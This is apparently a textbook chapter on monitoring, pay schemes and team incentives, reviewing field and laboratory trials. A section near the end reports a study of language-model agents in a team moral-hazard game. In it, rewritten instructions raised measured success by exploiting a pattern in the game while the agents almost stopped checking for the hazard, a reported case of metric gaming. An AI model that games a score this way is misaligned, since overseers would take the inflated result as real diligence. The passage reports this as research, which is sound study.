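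*Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) reviews other conditions that affect the hidden costs of control. These costs vanished in an experiment where agents saw control as legitimate. Fewer people reduced their effort in response to control online than in a laboratory. People who enjoyed the work for its own sake reacted worst, and even weak monitoring reduced effort when the principal and agent had social ties.

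In their own online experiment, workers positioned sliders on a screen for a fixed payment per slider. Under control, anyone who missed a minimum number got nothing. Workers did better when a person had chosen to impose the minimum, and raising it did no harm, but a minimum imposed by an algorithm had no effect. However, workers controlled by a person were less likely to entrust that person with any money in a later game. This is a weaker test of hidden costs than Falk and Kosfeld's, because the payment per slider gave workers a selfish reason to work even without control.

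Small payments can also reduce the effort people give willingly. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) gave students in Haifa a test of 50 questions. Students with no extra pay answered 28.4 correctly on average, those paid a tenth of a shekel per correct answer averaged 23.1, and those paid a whole shekel averaged 34.7. A bonus has to be large enough to make up for the willing effort it drives out.

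The agent may also respond to control by neglecting something the principal doesn't check. Belot and Schröder (2013), in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, hired students to sort euro coins and checked some of them for mistakes. The checks improved accuracy only when the penalties were harsh, but they made the students less punctual under mild penalties too. A manager who looked only at the error rate would have missed the drop in punctuality.

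The best evidence that such effects matter in an ordinary business comes from a large German bakery chain. In *Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2026), workers and managers rated how valuable each of the shops' checklists was and how much time it took. The firm then removed two of the least valued and most time-consuming checklists from a randomly chosen half of its shops. Sales rose, fewer shop managers left, and measurable problems did not increase.

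Workers did not seem to spend more time on production, so the gain probably came from their attitude to the firm. RFBerlin's summary of the trial, *When Checklists Backfire*, reports small increases in workers' sense that management trusted them (from 5.2 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale) and in their commitment (from 4.8 to 5.1). The benefits occurred only in shops where regional managers had predicted them, so a firm may be able to find out where it is checking too much by asking the people who oversee its shops. Friebel and colleagues report that the chain afterwards dropped a checklist that workers found demeaning and kept one that helped them coordinate production.

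## Testing a reward scheme with real workers

The rise in sales at the German bakery chain can be credited to dropping the checklists because the shops that dropped them were chosen at random. A principal can test other schemes in the same way before she commits to them. Such tests are useful because the calculations so far have taken the cost of effort, the agent's attitude to risk and the odds of each result as given, and a real employer rarely knows any of them.

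### Designing the trial

The simplest trial is to apply the new rule to a randomly chosen part of the workforce and keep the rest on the old one. If managers choose where to try the rule instead, they may pick the worst-performing sites, which tend to recover anyway, or the keenest, which would have done well under any rule. The principal can also randomise the strength of a rule, for example by checking 10 per cent of jobs at some sites and 40 per cent at others.

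Workers at the same site share customers and managers and talk to each other, so randomising whole sites is usually safer than randomising individual workers. The precision of the trial then depends more on the number of sites than on the number of workers. Suppose that sales growth varies between shops with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that a new bonus adds 3 points. With 193 shops split into two nearly equal groups, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a 3-point effect is only just distinguishable from chance. With ten shops, the standard error is 6.3 points, and the trial would provide almost no evidence about whether the bonus works.

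Higher output can come from harder work or from different workers. Suppose that five of a firm's ten workers make 2 units a day and the other five make 4. The firm switches to paying per unit, and three fast workers replace three slow ones. Average output rises from 3 to 3.6, a gain of 20 per cent, although nobody works harder. Comparing the same people before and after the switch isolates the change in effort, provided that nothing else changed at the same time.

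In a cleaner method, the firm randomly offers applicants either a flat wage or pay per unit, then switches a random half of each group to the other pay scheme after they accept. Differences in output between people who accepted the same offer but ended up on different pay reflect effort, while differences between people who accepted different offers but ended up on the same pay reflect who took the job. The firm should make sure that the switch leaves nobody worse off, or resentment will also affect the results.

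The measure of success must not depend on the rule being tested. If the principal doubles the number of checks, she will catch more shirkers even if nobody behaves differently, so she needs a separate measure, taken equally often in both groups, that doesn't affect pay. She also needs to measure conduct that the scheme doesn't reward. In the experiment with students who sorted euro coins, Belot and Schröder recorded theft as well as punctuality. About 10 per cent of the students stole, and checking their work for mistakes didn't change that.

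### Paying individuals by results

The best-known evidence on individual pay comes from Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States. In 1994 and 1995, the firm moved its installers from hourly wages to about $20 per unit installed, with a guaranteed minimum close to their old wage. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, followed 3,707 installers over 19 months. Safelite did not randomise the change, but it phased it in, so he could control for season and company-wide trends.

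Log output per installer was 0.36 higher under the new pay, with a standard error of 0.01. This is an increase of about 43 per cent, and the published article, Lazear (2000), reports 44 per cent. When Lazear compared the same installer's output under the old and new pay, the log increase fell to 0.20, or about 22 per cent. Slightly more than half of the gain therefore came from the same people installing more glass. The rest came from changes in who worked there, and possibly from the order in which Safelite switched its areas to the new pay.

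Paid sick hours fell by almost 60 per cent after the change, mostly because the workforce changed. The installers who took the most sick leave had left, and Safelite had hired people who took less. Individual installers took about as much as before, so the fall was not mainly a response to the incentive to turn up.

An installer's own pay rose by 9.6 per cent, so he kept about half of the value of his extra output. The average labour cost per unit fell from $44 to $35. Also as predicted, output varied more between installers once the fast ones had a reason to produce more, and the change made the most productive installers less likely to leave, relative to the others.

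Safelite limited the damage to quality by making quality verifiable. A badly fitted windshield usually breaks soon, and the firm knows who fitted it. That installer had to replace it in his own time and pay for the glass. Under another system, the firm gave the unpaid repair to a randomly chosen colleague in the same shop, and colleagues put pressure on anyone who caused too many of these repairs.

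New managers had arrived shortly before the change, and Lazear's adjustment for company-wide trends may not remove the effects of everything else they did. Safelite could also pay by results unusually easily, because a computer system built partly to track inventory already counted each installer's work. Lazear concluded that the choice of pay scheme matters, but that piece rates are not always better, since some firms would find it too expensive to measure output or protect quality. The study shows how people respond to pay for verifiable output, which is an easier problem than motivating effort that can be observed only imperfectly.

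Results can be worse when pay depends on beating colleagues. Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016), in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, ran a field experiment with more than 80 workers who made over 6,500 calls to donors. Relative pay raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but it also led to considerable cheating and sabotage, as expected from the earlier example with a prize of 50. Adding an unconditional bonus greatly reduced the misconduct. The standard model cannot explain this, because unconditional pay has no effect on its incentive constraint. The workers may have behaved better in return for the bonus.

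### Changing how closely the employer watches

Daniel Nagin and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, measured cheating separately from the checks that workers saw. They studied a telephone fund-raising firm whose callers earned more when they reported more pledges, and so had a reason to invent some. The firm called donors back to identify false pledges. During the trial, it varied how many it told callers about while continuing to measure the actual rate of false pledges.

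Some callers invented more pledges when the firm seemed to be catching fewer, as the agents in Becker's model of crime would. Many others did not react, and whether callers reacted was related to how well they thought their employer treated them.

This affects whether monitoring is worth its cost. In the earlier illustration, where a check cost 40 and effort cost 10, getting every agent to work cost the principal 40 per job. Suppose that 70 per cent of agents would work for a wage of 10 even if she never checked. Without checks, she would pay 14.3 for each finished job, and the full scheme with checks would be worthwhile only if a finished job were worth more than 100 to her. She can find out the share of willing workers only by varying the checks, and that share may fall if they see others get away with shirking.

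Duflo, Hanna and Ryan tested a combination of monitoring and pay in 113 rural schools in India. In 57 of the schools, chosen at random, teachers received cameras that stamped each photograph with the date and time, and their pay depended on the attendance the photographs showed. *Monitoring Works*, the 2008 version of their article, reports that teachers were absent 42 per cent of the time in the comparison schools and 21 per cent in the schools with cameras, which therefore had a teacher present on about a third more days.

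The trial alone cannot separate the effect of the cameras from that of the money, because every teacher with a camera also had the new pay. The pay rule helps to separate them, because it guaranteed 500 rupees a month and added 50 for each day after the tenth. A teacher who had missed most of a month could no longer get past the tenth day, so he had nothing to gain by coming in until the next month began, although the camera was still there. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2010), in *Incentives Work*, used this kind of variation to estimate how strongly teachers responded to money, and found that the response was enough to explain the whole difference between the two groups of schools. This finding, which the change of title reflects, depends on their model of how teachers choose between work and leisure, whereas the fall in absence comes directly from the randomisation.

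The scheme paid teachers for attendance, not teaching, so a teacher could have sat at his desk and done nothing. Pupils' test scores still rose by 0.17 standard deviations. Teachers have to be present to teach, so attendance did not compete with teaching here. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, the scheme might be hard to introduce in government schools, where teachers have more political power.

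Minibus drivers in Nairobi agree to give the owner a target sum each day and keep any fares beyond it, while the owner pays for repairs. This resembles the landlord's fixed rent, except that the driver can damage the property and is too poor to pay for the damage. Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2021), in *Monitoring in Target Contracts*, tested digital monitoring by fitting trackers to 255 minibuses, each the only one its owner had. For six months, they gave a random half of the owners an app that showed where the minibus went, how long it ran and how safely the driver drove. The trackers did not count passengers, so owners still could not see the fares.

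Drivers in both groups knew their minibuses had trackers, but the researchers did not tell them whether the owner could see the data. Any difference between the groups therefore had to come from what owners did with the information.

By the sixth month, drivers whose vehicle owners had the app worked about 1.5 hours a day longer, a 10 per cent increase on a day of about 14 hours. They stayed closer to their licensed routes and avoided the bumpy shortcuts that damage vehicles. Daily repair costs fell by about $2, or 46 per cent, while fares stayed about the same. UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024), a summary of the published article, reports that owners cut the daily target by about 5 per cent and that profit was up by almost 14 per cent in the fourth month. At $125, a device would pay for itself in less than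 three months.

Some of these results are firmer than others. The 2021 version found no statistically significant fall in the target. Its monthly estimates also depart from the analysis planned in advance, which would have pooled all six months, and the largest effects come late in the trial. Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024), in *Monitoring in Small Firms*, describe the evidence that some owners bought another minibus as only suggestive.

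This trial is also unusual in estimating who gained. By the 2021 version's estimates, the relationship before monitoring was worth $1,116 more to an owner and $442 more to a driver than their alternatives. Monitoring raised the owner's value by about $41. It lowered the driver's by about $31, because the extra hours outweighed the slightly higher pay. Their combined value rose by only 0.6 per cent, so much of the owner's gain was rent the driver had previously kept, as with the closer inspection in the pass–fail example.

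These estimates rest on strong assumptions. The model discounts the future by 1 per cent a day, so a dollar earned in six months counts as only 16 cents. It also predicts a smaller rise in owners' profit and a larger rise in drivers' pay than actually occurred. In addition, 98 per cent of drivers said they preferred driving with the device because owners trusted them more. Drivers may value that trust in ways the model leaves out, or they may have been reluctant to complain about a device their employers liked.

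### Paying groups

A garment factory that moved from individual to group piece rates over three years is a natural comparison for Safelite. Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003), in *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity*, found that productivity rose by 14 per cent on average, although output should have fallen if each sewer cared only about her own share of the group's pay. The gain was largest for the earliest teams and shrank as more workers joined teams.

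The factory did not randomise, and workers could at first choose whether to join a team. The most productive tended to join first, many for lower pay, which suggests that they liked working in a team. Hamilton and colleagues attribute much of the gain to collaborative skills that are of little use to someone sewing alone. Pay and working methods changed together, so the 14 per cent gain reflects the combined effect of both.

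From February 1995, Continental Airlines promised all 35,000 hourly employees a bonus in any month when the airline met a company-wide goal. Aviation Week's *Continental* reported that the airline had to rank fifth or better for on-time arrivals, and that the first payment was $65 each, or $2.3 million in total. If one baggage handler's extra effort raised the chance of meeting the goal by one in ten thousand, it would earn him less than a cent on average, so theory would predict that the bonus had little effect on effort.

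Knez and Simester (2001), in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines*, concluded that the bonus raised performance anyway. According to their 2000 working paper, they compared airports where staff were eligible for the bonus with airports where they were not, which removes the effect of anything that changed across the whole airline. They argue that staff worked in small autonomous groups whose members watched one another.

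Monitoring by colleagues can explain why a group works hard once its members want to, but the bonus gave even a whole group little financial reason to want to. If twenty people together raised the chance of the bonus by one in 500, each would gain 13 cents on average. The bonus may therefore have worked partly by making clear what the airline wanted, or by giving people a reason to disapprove of a slow colleague. Some of the improvement may also have come from the gaming of arrival times described earlier.

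In *Team incentives and performance* (2017), Guido Friebel, Matthias Heinz and colleagues report a randomised trial of a smaller group bonus. A retail bakery chain with 193 shops and 1,300 employees offered a bonus to randomly chosen sales teams. Sales rose by 3 per cent, and each dollar of bonus brought in $3.80 in sales and $2.10 in profit. Each shop has about seven staff, so one person's effort makes a visible difference to the total. The researchers found little sign that peer pressure caused the increase. They suggest that the staff's efforts reinforced one another, as when a quick colleague at the till makes it worthwhile to restock the shelves faster.

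These results contradict the cruder prediction that people in a group will hardly respond to group pay. They don't contradict Holmström's proof about partnerships, because in these cases an employer paid the bonus out of her own profits and kept most of what the extra effort produced.

Laboratory experiments can test group schemes more directly, because the experimenter sets the cost of effort and knows what selfish players should do. In *Productivity under Group Incentives* (1997), Haig Nalbantian and Andrew Schotter compared several schemes in which subjects chose an effort level and paid its cost. Subjects chose higher effort when groups competed than when a single group had to meet a target. Monitoring also worked, but only when the chance of a check was high, which would make it expensive.

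They also found that a group's performance under one scheme depended on its experience under the previous one. A theory that predicts only one outcome for each scheme cannot explain this. The finding is consistent with schemes that have several equilibria, such as an all-or-nothing target, because a group that has learned to expect shirking will go on shirking. An employer who replaces a failed bonus with a better one may therefore get a poor result at first. A trial that gives several schemes to the same people should vary their order.

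In a more recent experiment, people did real tasks instead of choosing numbers. *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers* (Freeman, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared equal sharing, individual piece rates and a winner-take-all contest. People worked separately, and each person's contribution was identifiable. Equal sharing produced the highest team output, although the standard prediction is that piece rates do best because they give each worker the full reward for his own effort.

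Applying this to an ordinary workplace would be risky. People who share pay for an hour may enjoy helping one another, but after a year they might resent the slowest member. A single session also leaves out turnover, which produced almost half of the gain at Safelite. A fast worker on an equal share has a reason to look for another job.

### Language models facing a team's incentives

An experimenter can set an artificial agent's payoffs as exactly as a laboratory subject's and can repeat the test thousands of times. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) used such agents to test the condition behind Holmström's result on teams, that a member makes an effort only if his own share of the benefit covers the cost of that effort.

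In the game, each agent must choose an option in its own case, and one option is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by paying a fee, and it can then post a warning. An agent that doesn't pay can instead earn 0.35 by answering an easy question. In the main test, a scripted partner ensured that the team always succeeded if the agent paid and always failed if it didn't. Team success was worth 1 in total, so an agent with a share s of it gains s − 0.35 − k by paying a fee of k. With a fee of 0.10, it should pay only if its share is at least 0.45, although paying would make the two agents better off in total whatever its share.

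Malenfant varied the share and the fee over 3,015 decisions per model. For three models, the share at which they began to pay more than half the time followed the predicted line across nine fees. The average error was 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows how often each of these models paid when its private gain from paying was slightly negative, zero or slightly positive. Each figure is based on 405 decisions.

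| | Gain of −0.05 | Gain of 0 | Gain of +0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5, paid more than half the time at every share and fee. Fable paid in 98 per cent of the cases where paying cost it more than it gained, and Opus in 46 per cent. Both identified the more profitable choice every time when asked, so they had not miscalculated. In their written reasoning, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice. Like the callers who did not invent pledges when checks became rarer, they put in effort that the theory would not predict.

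This test stated the payoffs openly, whereas employees seldom know theirs so precisely. Behaviour also changed when Malenfant removed the script and let two copies of a model play the whole game. In that version, an agent acting only for itself should stop paying once the fee passes 0.15, while the pair gains from payment up to a fee of 0.30. GPT-5.6 Sol paid 99 per cent of the time at 0.15 and 70 per cent at 0.30, so it behaved more like a partner than a free rider. Fable, which had almost always paid in the scripted test, paid only 6 per cent of the time at 0.15. Each figure comes from three runs of 15 games, but the reversal is far too large to be chance. A principal should therefore be cautious about predicting how an agent will behave on the job from its behaviour in a simplified test.

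Malenfant also showed why a trial should record how workers got their results. An automatic method rewrote the instructions given to Muse Spark to raise its score. Team success rose from 22 to 100 per cent, while the share of agents that paid to look up the hazard fell from 51 to 0.3 per cent. In the original game, the unsafe option always looked the most valuable, and the new instructions relied on this pattern. When Malenfant removed the link between apparent value and safety, success fell to 12.5 per cent, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero. Anyone who had measured only team success would have concluded that the new instructions made the agents more diligent.

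### Predictions without a test

Workers in these studies responded to pay in the predicted direction, and owners who got better signals used them to write better contracts, as the informativeness principle implies. Where the predictions failed, people and models mostly did more than their own payoffs justified, as with the callers who ignored the audit rate, the staff at Continental and the subjects who shared their pay equally. A principal who designs pay for a purely selfish agent may therefore spend more than she needs to.

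The field trials provide much less evidence on how wages trade off against checks. The rule that halving the share of jobs checked requires doubling the wage is central to deciding how much to monitor, but no trial varied wages and checks independently. A firm could do this with four groups of sites. In the earlier illustration, agents should work if the firm checks half the jobs at a wage of 20 or a quarter at a wage of 40, but shirk if it checks a quarter at 20. Agents in the fourth group, with half the jobs checked at 40, should work no harder than those in the other two groups that work, so the firm would be wasting the extra money it spends on them.

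The studies also did not compare a single prize for ten tasks with ten separate bonuses, although a firm could try this cheaply on work that it already grades. The firm could just as easily vary the lenient pass marks that suit long records, because it would need to change only one number.

Winter's unequal bonuses for identical workers would be harder to test in a firm, which would have to explain to half its staff why they earned less for the same job. A laboratory is a better place to start. An experimenter could give either equal or ranked bonuses to groups that have already settled on shirking, and see which groups start working again.
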